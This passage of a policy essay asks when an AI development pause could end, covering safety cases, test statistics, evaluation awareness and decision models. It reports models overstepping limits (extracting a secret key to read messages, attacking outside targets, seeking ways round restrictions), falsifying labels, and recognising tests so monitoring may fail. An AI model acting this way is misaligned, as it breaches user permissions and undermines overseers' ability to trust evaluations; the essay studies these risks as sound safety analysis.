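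He has also argued that people can never be sure of a verifier, because they would need another verifier to check it, and so on. This worry is more serious, but Dalrymple and colleagues answer it well. A few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a proof, even though finding one can be enormously difficult. People have to trust that code, but they can read it for themselves.

Yampolskiy's strongest point is that people can't predict in detail what a more intelligent system will do. They may still be able to predict some limits on what it does. Nobody can foresee a strong chess program's next move, but anyone who knows the rules can check that the move is legal. Nobody has come close to writing rules for the world that are as clear as the rules of chess and still exclude everything dangerous, and we don't know whether anyone can. Yampolskiy may turn out to be right for that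 reason, but no theorem shows that he is.

### If only a proof will do

If "safe" means proved safe, and the impossibility arguments are correct that such proof is impossible, then a pause until AI is safe is a permanent ban.

Some accept this, including Yampolskiy, who thinks people should build narrow AI tools for particular problems and never build superintelligence. His position is consistent, and he openly declines to offer the exit condition that critics demand. But it depends on two premises, that safety can't be proved and that only proof would justify calling a system safe. The theorems don't establish the first premise for systems designed to be provable, and they don't establish the second.

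Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people use smartphones every day with no proof that an app won't set off a chain of events that starts a nuclear war. They think it's unclear whether people could ever have the same practical confidence in a superintelligence. They may be right to doubt it, but the reason would be a superintelligence's power and unfamiliarity, not a theorem that applies equally to phones. An advocate of a permanent ban therefore has to argue that no evidence short of proof could ever justify the risk.

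Other advocates of a pause can ask for proof where people know how to write the specification, such as for the locks on a data centre or the switch that turns its chips off. DeepMind's work on Signal suggests that such proofs are becoming practical. These advocates would still need another kind of evidence about the model itself.

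## Safety cases and the evidence they need

Regulators license airliners, nuclear reactors and medicines without a mathematical proof of safety or a general definition of "safe". They pick particular harms, decide how often they will tolerate each one or what evidence they want, and leave the manufacturer to show that the product qualifies. Many advocates of a pause want governments to treat AI the same way.

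### How regulators license aircraft, reactors and drugs

American and European rules for large passenger aircraft require any system failure that would probably destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable". Regulators take this to mean a probability of less than one in a billion per hour of flight. They derived the figure from the accident record. Airliners then had about one serious accident per million hours, and faulty systems caused roughly a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they divided that rate equally among the hundred or so ways they assumed an aircraft could fail catastrophically.

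For each reactor, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of operation, and one large early release of radioactivity per 100,000 years. The world has a little over 400 reactors, so if they all only just met the first benchmark, there would be a case of serious core damage about every 25 years. The commission also set a broader goal that the risk of reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying soon after an accident of any other kind.

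The safety engineer in the AI debate wanted risk thresholds like these. Medicine mostly does without them. American law requires substantial evidence from well-controlled trials that a drug works, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then judges whether its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who would take it. The FDA has no single figure for acceptable harm, and a side effect that would rule out a headache pill may be acceptable in a cancer drug.

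David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, wants AI companies to copy the backup systems that stop a human error from becoming a disaster at nuclear plants and busy airports, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. But he also thinks that keeping dangerous autonomous agents under control will take a new science. Aviation regulators could set their threshold because they had decades of accidents to count and engineers who understood the parts, both of which AI lacks.

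### Who has to show what

Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, compares AI with drug licensing. A company that wants to sell a drug has to persuade the regulator, and nobody expects worried patients to define a safe drug first. Applied to AI, this burden-of-proof reply runs as follows:

1. Anyone who wants to expose the public to a possible catastrophe should first show that the risk is acceptably small.
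2. Companies trying to build superintelligence would expose the public to such a risk, and they have not shown that it is small.
3. So governments should not let them go ahead until they have shown it.

The burden-of-proof reply is a good answer to the knowledge argument, because none of its premises requires an advocate to say what safe AI is. Some campaigners also say they don't owe companies any criteria for resuming development. They may be right, but somebody has to set those criteria, as the FDA does for drugs. The reply establishes who has to show that AI is safe, but doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

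Many people worry most about an AI that hides its intentions even under close examination. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that if companies had to "prove" this wasn't happening, they would not manage it in six months and might not for decades or even centuries. This objection is strongest if "prove" means establish for certain, which drug regulators have never demanded. A lower standard would be easier to meet, but it is hard to write one that a deceptive system couldn't also meet.

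Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in reply to Tegmark that a general-purpose technology has no test comparable to a drug trial. In a drug trial, researchers give one product at stated doses to people with one disease, and they decide beforehand which outcomes to count. By contrast, the same AI model may draft a contract and look for flaws in a bank's software, so it is unclear what a trial of it would measure.

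Ball is right that no single trial could show a general-purpose model to be safe for everything. But regulators could demand evidence about particular harms, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen or breaking into computers outside an assigned task. They already regulate electricity this way, by licensing power stations and setting standards for kettles instead of licensing electricity for every use. Their list of AI harms would leave out any that nobody had thought of. Drug licensing has the same gap, since doctors prescribe drugs for uses that no trial covered, but the gap matters more for AI because a capable agent, unlike a drug, can find new ways of doing damage.

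### A safety case, step by step

A developer who has to show that a system is safe can do so with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a given use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and industries from car-making to healthcare have since adopted them.

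*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that the systems do not pose "unacceptable risk". This definition is more precise than it may sound, because a regulator can put a number on the acceptable risk of a particular harm, as aviation regulators did, which nobody can do for safety in general.

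OpenAI has recently given outsiders part of such an argument to check. In November 2026 it agreed to let a team of six from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, spend four months inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess. "Subversion" in these claims means covertly working against the developer's intentions. Arranged as a safety case, they would look like this:

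1. Training did not encourage subversion. The evidence would be the training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce any. The evidence would be the test results.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff used them. The evidence would be the behaviour that monitors flagged.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it. The evidence would be trials of the monitoring systems.
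5. So if these models were inclined to subvert their developer, there would probably be some sign of it, and there is none.

A reviewer would then look for doubts about each step. Training might have encouraged subversion in a way that nobody spotted in the data, and the tests might have been too easy. The claim about detection deserves the most attention, because if OpenAI couldn't detect subversion, the tests and records would look clean whether or not there was any. A safety case shows dependencies like this, which a list of good test scores would leave out. Even a perfect version of this safety case would cover only covert subversion, not honest mistakes or misuse by customers.

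Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including some of the evidence, but may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz calls the choice of assessors good but complains that they have less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

In *Safety Cases* (2024), an early and influential paper, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer might use into four families.

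| Family | What the developer argues | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried | Evidence that it is more capable than tests suggested |
| Control | It might try, but the safeguards around it would stop it | A way past the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause a catastrophe, but it will behave as intended | Good behaviour that depends on the situation |
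| Deference | AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge it safe | Doubts about the advisers |

Inability is the easiest of these arguments to support, but developers can no longer use it for some harms. In 2024 Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers could no longer rule out that it could cause a catastrophe. GPT-6 Astra made part of that scenario real, because a safety case for it cannot rely on an inability to hack. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

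The remaining options are control and trustworthiness, with deference still far off. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so during training it depends heavily on cutting models off from the internet and watching them. But customers want models that can use the internet, and OpenAI explains that alignment becomes increasingly important as a model gets broader access. The safety case for a released model therefore depends more on trustworthiness than the case for a model in training does, and it is harder to show that a model is trustworthy than to show that its restrictions work.

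### OpenAI's guidelines and an engineering critique

In late September 2026, as it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from grades. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

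*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (roughly, "OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), by 卜, gives the fullest account of the procedure. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company must start its plan for pausing every affected run. A run also pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to an urgent alert.

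Under these rules, a run pauses when its safety case fails and presumably resumes once a repaired case has survived the dissent report and the vetoes. Many proposals for a much larger pause are less definite about when it would start and end. But the people with the vetoes work for the company that wants to finish the run, and a reviewer still needs some standard for deciding that a case is good enough. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. By November OpenAI also required one safety review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before public release.

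In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz wasn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but thought fully implementing them would put the company "miles ahead" of where it was.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, criticised AI safety cases in March. AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to their record in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this works only if the researchers also adopt those industries' methods, and they find that AI safety cases often don't use them. In one published example, evidence is listed beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connects the evidence to the claim.

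Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. Engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and keep revising the case until they scrap the machine. AI developers tend to finish a model, test it, and then argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A test such as firing a dead bird into an engine is one part of a much longer argument that the aircraft is safe. They also warn of "paper safety", in which people write a safety case merely to confirm a decision already made.

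OpenAI's guidelines meet some of this criticism, since they start with the training data and require a dissent report, in which someone argues against the safety case. Feakins and colleagues might not welcome this report. They point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected a similar device, the risk case. But the risk case's inventors meant it to replace safety cases, whereas OpenAI uses the dissent report alongside them. Used that way, it seems a sensible guard against paper safety.

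The complaint about design is much harder to meet, since nobody designs a model's weights. Until developers can explain what most of the weights do, a safety case for a frontier model will have to depend heavily on tests.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a system fails in a fixed proportion *p* of trials, and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find out what a clean record rules out, look for the failure rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

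1. Set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3.
4. So *p* is about 3/*n*.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials would be less than 5%. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 3/*n*, and call this the rule of three.

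| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

A drug trial with 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that harms one patient in 2,000, which is one reason regulators keep collecting reports after approving a drug. To show by testing alone that an aircraft meets the one-in-a-billion threshold, a manufacturer would have to fly it for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without such a failure.

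Aircraft engineers avoid this by reasoning from the parts. Suppose an aircraft has three hydraulic systems and each fails in one hour out of a thousand. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours, and the engineers need to test each system for only a few thousand hours. The calculation depends on the failures being independent, and they aren't always. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems at once.

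OpenAI also relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. But a more capable model may be both better at escaping isolation and harder to monitor, so the layers could fail together when they are most needed. Nobody can yet reliably estimate how independent the layers are, so multiplying their failure rates could understate the risk that all of them fail.

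The largest test that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra illustrates what can be established with the rule of three. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had previously given to AI agents. A monitor rated each result for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model extracted a service's secret key without permission and used it to read messages.

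GPT-6 Astra received 34 ratings of 3 or higher, about one in 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It received no rating of 4, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the rate of such actions is below about one in 18,000. This result is useful but not very reassuring for a popular product. If customers gave the model a hypothetical ten million tasks a day, a rate just below that limit would mean more than 500 such actions daily.

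The calculation also assumes that the monitor caught every case. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to about one in 9,000. OpenAI reports that only false alarms and artificial examples have produced a rating of 4, so nobody knows how well the monitor would detect a real case.

### Tests that don't represent real use

The rule of three works only if the trials resemble the situations a system will encounter and the system behaves the same way in the trials as it would elsewhere. Three million trials of a car tyre on dry roads without a slip won't show how often it slips in the rain.

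*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model that could work on its own for long periods. The model failed in ways that none of the existing tests had caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and then restored limited access. This was a sensible response, but each new test covered a failure that had already happened.

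The results for GPT-6 Astra vary widely between tests. Some tests come from OpenAI, one from Apollo and one from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's honeypot test | Attacking a tempting service outside the assigned task | 0% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | A rating of 3 or higher for misaligned behaviour | 0.063% |
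| Apollo's data-labelling task | Falsifying labels | 0.17% |
| The UK institute's hacking exercise | Malicious actions against outside targets | 12% |
| OpenAI's test of respect for warnings | Looking for a way round a restriction | 19% |

These tests measure different things, so their figures needn't match. But the honeypot test, which OpenAI built after the attack on Hugging Face, is fairly similar to the British exercise. In both, a model with a very hard hacking problem can attack something else instead. In the British exercise, GPT-6 Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether it could use the internet, and still did so in 2 of 500 when they explicitly prohibited it. The institute simulated everything, so the attacks harmed nobody.

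Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI expanded its account of what the tests could show. It now says the result of zero in the honeypot test doesn't establish that the model would respect every limit in real use, because the test involves only two planted services during unusually difficult challenges. This description is fair, and it makes the result much less impressive than it looked when OpenAI announced it.

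### When the model recognises the test

Better sampling can fix a test that leaves out common situations. It helps much less if the model can detect that it is in a test, because it may then behave differently even when the task is a perfect copy of an ordinary one.

Apollo looked for this awareness of being tested in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning and found it in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The rate for an older model, GPT-5.5, was 27.7% at the high setting. Apollo also had only three days for its tests. It told OpenAI that, for these reasons, the low rates of misbehaviour it had found were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

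Suppose a model recognises a proportion *a* of tests, at random, and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests can reveal failures, so *n* tests without a failure put an upper limit of about 3/((1 − *a*)*n*) on the failure rate. In one version of the data-labelling task, whose instructions explained the harm that false labels would do, Apollo found no failures in 20,000 runs. The rule of three gives a limit of 0.015%, but if the model had recognised half of those runs as tests, the limit would be 0.03%.

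This assumes that a model recognises tests at random, which it won't. An impossible task next to a badly protected server looks far more like a test than a request to tidy a spreadsheet does, so the tests a model recognises are likely to be the ones that offer it a chance to do serious harm, which matter most. Testers could make up for random recognition by running twice as many tests, but if the model recognises every test of this kind, *a* is 1 for those tests and no number of trials will help.

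The percentages count only the awareness that the model put into words, so they could be too low, because it may have recognised other tests silently. They could also be misleadingly high, because a model can notice a test and still behave as it would have done anyway. A figure of 50.6% therefore means that testers can't tell which results to trust, not that half of the results are wrong. OpenAI suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded much like tests whose questions the model saw during training.

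OpenAI made a reasonable attempt to check its simulation. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mix of models. After OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious ratings than its predecessor. OpenAI also had another model try to tell each simulated record from the real one. It picked the simulation 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

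This is decent evidence that GPT-6 Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a licence based on a risk threshold requires knowing how often GPT-6 Astra misbehaves, and this is weaker evidence of that, because a distortion that affects both models may make both measured rates too low without changing their ranking.

Awareness also makes bad results harder to interpret. In the British exercise, the model often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded that they were fake, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But the institute points out that in real incidents, other companies' models have wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated before acting outside their limits. The institute was still running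 experiments on how much the belief mattered.

The problem seems to be growing, since OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, although the two scored about the same on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz infers that developers are losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time, which would make an equal score weaker evidence of alignment. That seems right unless OpenAI's tests have improved enough to compensate. The September guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting levels of recognition that would block further progress. Such a limit would help, but a developer might meet it with a model that still recognises tests and has stopped saying so.

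### What someone could write today

An advocate of a pause can write a fairly exact exit condition for models like today's. It might require an agent to carry out 30,000 tasks, chosen by outside testers from real use, without ever entering a computer outside its assignment. A pass would suggest a failure rate of at most about one in 10,000. The condition could also require that a judge be unable to tell the tests from real work, and that the developer first release the model to a small group and compare its behaviour there with what the tests predicted. If the prediction were badly wrong, the developer would lose its licence.

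People would argue about the numbers, and they would need a separate condition for each harm. The companies' capability thresholds are a start, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that company policies also set conditions for halting development. But each company now largely decides for itself which tests it must pass. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence".

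Researchers can trust a test once they have compared its results with the model's behaviour after a limited release and found that the results predicted it. Nobody can make that comparison for a system far more capable than today's without building one, and a test that works for GPT-6 Astra may stop working for a model that always recognises the test. Researchers could check whether their tests keep predicting correctly from one generation of models to the next. A long run of successes would justify some confidence about the next small step, but much less about a jump to superintelligence.

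Advocates of a pause can describe the kind of safety argument they would want for superintelligence. It could, for example, rest on evidence about a system's inner workings that doesn't depend on its good behaviour in tests, or on a formal proof about the controls that contain it. But neither they nor the companies hoping to build superintelligence can name a measurement that anyone has shown to work. According to the burden-of-proof reply, the companies are the ones who need such a measurement.

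## Weighing the risk of resuming against the cost of waiting

Nobody can yet show that a superintelligence would be safe, but a pause could also end once pausing became riskier than continuing, as Aaronson allowed in his question. Published models that compare the two risks lead to very different recommendations, from never switching the AI on to launching it immediately.

### The precautionary principle

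In its weak form, the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty about a grave harm is no excuse for failing to prevent it. Governments adopted a version of this in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In the strong form, nobody may do something that could cause a grave harm until they have shown that it won't.

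The weak form of the precautionary principle can justify starting a pause, but it gives no reason to continue one forever. It only rules out the argument that people should wait for proof of danger before acting. The Rio Declaration also requires measures to be cost-effective, and a pause no longer meets that requirement once the losses from another year of it outweigh the danger it removes.

The strong form would forbid advanced AI for as long as a catastrophe remained possible, which may be forever. But a pause could also cause grave harm. It might leave people without a defence against an engineered pandemic, or leave a secret military project as the only one developing advanced AI. Anyone who applies the strong form consistently must therefore forbid the pause too. It leads to a permanent pause only if people apply it to the risks of AI and ignore the risks of pausing. The legal scholar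 Cass Sunstein has objected to the strong form in general on the same grounds, arguing that it forbids every option, including regulation, and so gives no guidance.

An advocate might reply that extinction is irreversible, whereas people can always end a pause. This is a good reason to give extinction far more weight than delay. But if the world without advanced AI also runs some risk of extinction, irreversibility is a reason against waiting as well as against resuming.

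### A rule for ending a pause

Let p(t) be the chance of a catastrophe if development resumes after t years. Let L be the loss a catastrophe would cause and c the cost of each year of waiting, in the same units. The expected loss from a pause of t years is L·p(t) + c·t. If the risk falls during the pause, a longer pause makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The best length follows in three steps:

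1. The expected loss changes at the rate L·p′(t) + c, where p′(t) is the rate at which the risk changes. It is negative while the risk is falling.
2. So waiting a little longer lowers the expected loss as long as −L·p′(t) is greater than c.
3. If the risk falls more and more slowly, the pause should end when −L·p′(t) has dropped to c.

In other words, people should keep waiting while another year prevents more expected harm than it costs.

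Suppose the risk starts at 10% and falls by about 18% of its current value each year, so that p(t) = 0.10·e^(−0.2t). A catastrophe does 100 units of harm and a year of waiting does 0.5, so a catastrophe is as bad as 200 years of delay. With L as the harm from a catastrophe, waiting reduces expected harm at a yearly rate of −L·p′(t) = 2·e^(−0.2t). This rate falls to 0.5 when e^(−0.2t) is 0.25, after about 6.9 years. The pause ends then, with a remaining risk of 2.5%.

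The first year of this pause lowers the risk from 10% to 8.2%. This reduces the expected loss by 1.8, while the year of waiting adds 0.5. An eighth year would lower the risk only from about 2.5% to 2.0%, which would reduce the expected loss by less than the 0.5 added by waiting. Ending the pause after 6.9 years brings the total expected loss, including the loss from waiting, down from 10 to about 6. A pause of twenty years would be slightly worse than no pause.

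The results change a great deal with the decay rate, which is the 0.2 in the formula.

| Decay rate | Best length of pause | Remaining risk | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No pause | 10% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 5% | 8.5 |
| 0.2 | 6.9 years | 2.5% | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 years | 1% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 3.0 years | 0.5% | 2.0 |

At a decay rate of 0.05, the benefit of waiting equals the cost at the start and then falls below it, so no pause is worthwhile. The case for a pause therefore depends on how fast it would lower the risk, not on whether the risk would ever reach zero. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous but expects research to achieve almost nothing has a poor argument for a temporary pause, but may have a better one for a ban.

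Nobody has to define "safe" to apply this rule. Development resumes at a 2.5% chance of catastrophe, which few people would call safe, only because waiting longer would do more harm than good. But somebody still has to define a catastrophe and estimate how likely it is, which would take much of the evidence that goes into a safety case.

### Problems with the rule

Nobody has measured p(t). In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the median worried participant began at 25% and the median sceptic at 0.1%. If these were the starting risks in the example, the worried participant would want a pause of 11.5 years and the sceptic would want none. They would also have to agree on how fast the risk was falling, which is probably harder to estimate than the risk itself.

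The risk may not fall smoothly either. Suppose it stays at 10% for nine years and then a breakthrough cuts it to 1% in the tenth. A ten-year pause would be worthwhile, since it would cost 5 and save 9, but someone who looked only at the latest year's progress would have ended the pause long before the breakthrough. Anyone using the rule therefore has to forecast future research progress as well as review past progress.

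Waiting can also add to the danger. Less careful rivals may catch up. If chips keep improving during a pause, companies could train much larger models as soon as it ends, with little chance to learn from the models in between. If these effects add half a percentage point of risk each year, the cost of waiting in the example doubles and the pause halves to about 3.5 years.

Some people think no number of years of delay could be as bad as human extinction. On that view L is infinite, and the pause continues for as long as the risk keeps falling. If L is very large but finite, the pause can be shorter than one might expect. If a catastrophe were a billion times as bad as a year's delay, the pause in the example would last about 84 years and end with a risk of five in a billion. But this assumes that researchers could keep cutting the risk by 18% a year for 84 years, which is very optimistic.

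*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) avoids this difficulty by comparing two extinction risks, the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence and the continuing background risk that something else destroys humanity first. In the model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate at which safety improves has fallen to the background risk. In an example with an invented background risk of 0.1% a year, the pause lasts about 15 years, and launching then carries a risk of about 0.5%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble even more.

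A permanent ban needs a separate comparison. The rule lets the cost of waiting grow without limit, which makes any ban look infinitely bad, but a ban that everyone obeyed would also remove the risk. The expected loss from the best pause, about 6 in the example, should instead be compared with the total value of what people would forgo by never building the system. The pause is better if that total is 20, but the ban is better if it is 4, perhaps because ordinary medicine would eventually find most of the same cures.

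### Jones on growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how long people should run a dangerous AI instead of how long they should wait for a safer one. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that the AI makes living standards grow by 10% a year while it runs, but also brings a fixed chance of extinction each year. The stopping point depends on the value of a year of life, v, measured in years of consumption:

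1. Running the AI for another year raises consumption by a proportion g, here 10%.
2. It also brings a chance δ of extinction, so the expected loss is δ·v.
3. People should run the AI while δ·v is less than g, and stop when v reaches g/δ.

Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year, so v is 6. If the risk is 1% a year, g/δ is 10, and people should run the AI until they are rich enough for v to rise to 10. If the risk is 2% a year, g/δ is 5, which is below v, and they should never switch it on.

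How long v takes to rise to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer but accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, and people should stop after 4.5 years, accepting a 4% chance of extinction.

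In a second model, people face a risk of extinction once, when they adopt the AI, and then keep the AI for good. The table gives the highest risk they should accept.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite wealth | AI brings 10% growth and halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than rapid growth does, but longer lives justify far more risk. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are "in the same units", because both concern whether people live or die.

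If AI brings only wealth, people who care more about future generations should accept less risk of extinction. With γ at 2 and infinite wealth, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when the future gets more weight. But if AI also halves death rates, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too. This result depends on adding up wellbeing across everyone who will ever live, and many people would see accepting a 91% chance of extinction as a reason to reject that method.

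SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* traces the work to back-of-the-envelope maths, and Jones writes that the yearly risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up". The models are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for the numbers they produce. They leave out safety research, and Jones grants that it may be best to delay using the AI while people can still lower the risk, and to apply calculations like his once they can't.

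In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Tom Houlden (2024) added a six-month pause to the first model. The pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, and AI brings 30% growth. The pause helped only if extra consumption kept much of its value and either people cared a lot about the future or the pause achieved the larger reduction. It increased the value of the future by 3.27% in the best case, and reduced it by around 0.4% when those conditions weren't met. When extra consumption loses its value quickly (a high γ), people would run the AI only briefly, which is probably why making it safer gains them so little.

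Houlden also calculated how long a pause should last if the risk fell by 10% or 20% a year, and at first found that no pause was best under most settings. In August 2025 he added a correction, because the code had compared each pause only with slightly longer or shorter ones. A better search found that a pause was best under some of those settings. A programming error can change the results of such models, as can a disputed value.

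### Bostrom on launching superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book helped make the dangers of superintelligence widely known, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people now alive should often accept a high risk to get it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares them to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will soon die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

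Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it today kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy if (1 − x)·1,400 > 40, or x is below about 97%.

That compares launching now with never launching. People who can wait for safer AI should accept much less risk. In Bostrom's model, waiting pays until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Here m₀ is the yearly death rate now, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The decay rate of the risk is r. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105, and people should launch when the risk is down to about 19%. These are some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

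| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A high starting risk can justify a long pause, unless safety improves so fast that the work is soon done or so slowly that waiting gains too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. Valuing later years less than earlier ones usually lengthens the wait. With a discount of 3% a year and no safety progress, the best choice in Bostrom's model is never to launch if the risk is 50% or more.

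For the earlier example, where the risk starts at 10% and decays at a rate of 0.2, Bostrom's formula gives no pause at all instead of 6.9 years. The example treated a year of waiting as 1/200 as bad as a catastrophe. In Bostrom's model it is about 1/40 as bad, because one person in forty dies during that year and misses the chance of a very long life. That figure depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If a successful superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the same formula would give a pause of about five years.

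How much people lose by waiting also depends on how long they have left to live. If the risk falls by 10% a year, then under the formula someone with ten years left should accept a launch at a risk of 48%, while someone with sixty years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%. Bostrom adds that if policy gives extra weight to people who are badly off, including the old and the sick, the best launch date moves earlier. But a heart patient who chooses surgery risks only his own life, whereas a launch at the risk an older person would accept exposes younger people to that risk too.

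Bostrom counts only people alive now and leaves the interests of future generations for later work, so he doesn't answer people whose main reason for a pause is that extinction would prevent all future lives. He also says that his analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

### A short pause just before the danger

If a pause can last only a year or two, its timing matters a great deal. Researchers may learn more about a dangerous system by studying it, or one very like it, than by studying much earlier ones. Some people therefore want to save the pause until just before AI becomes dangerous. Amodei's view that a pause made little sense in 2023 rests on similar reasoning.

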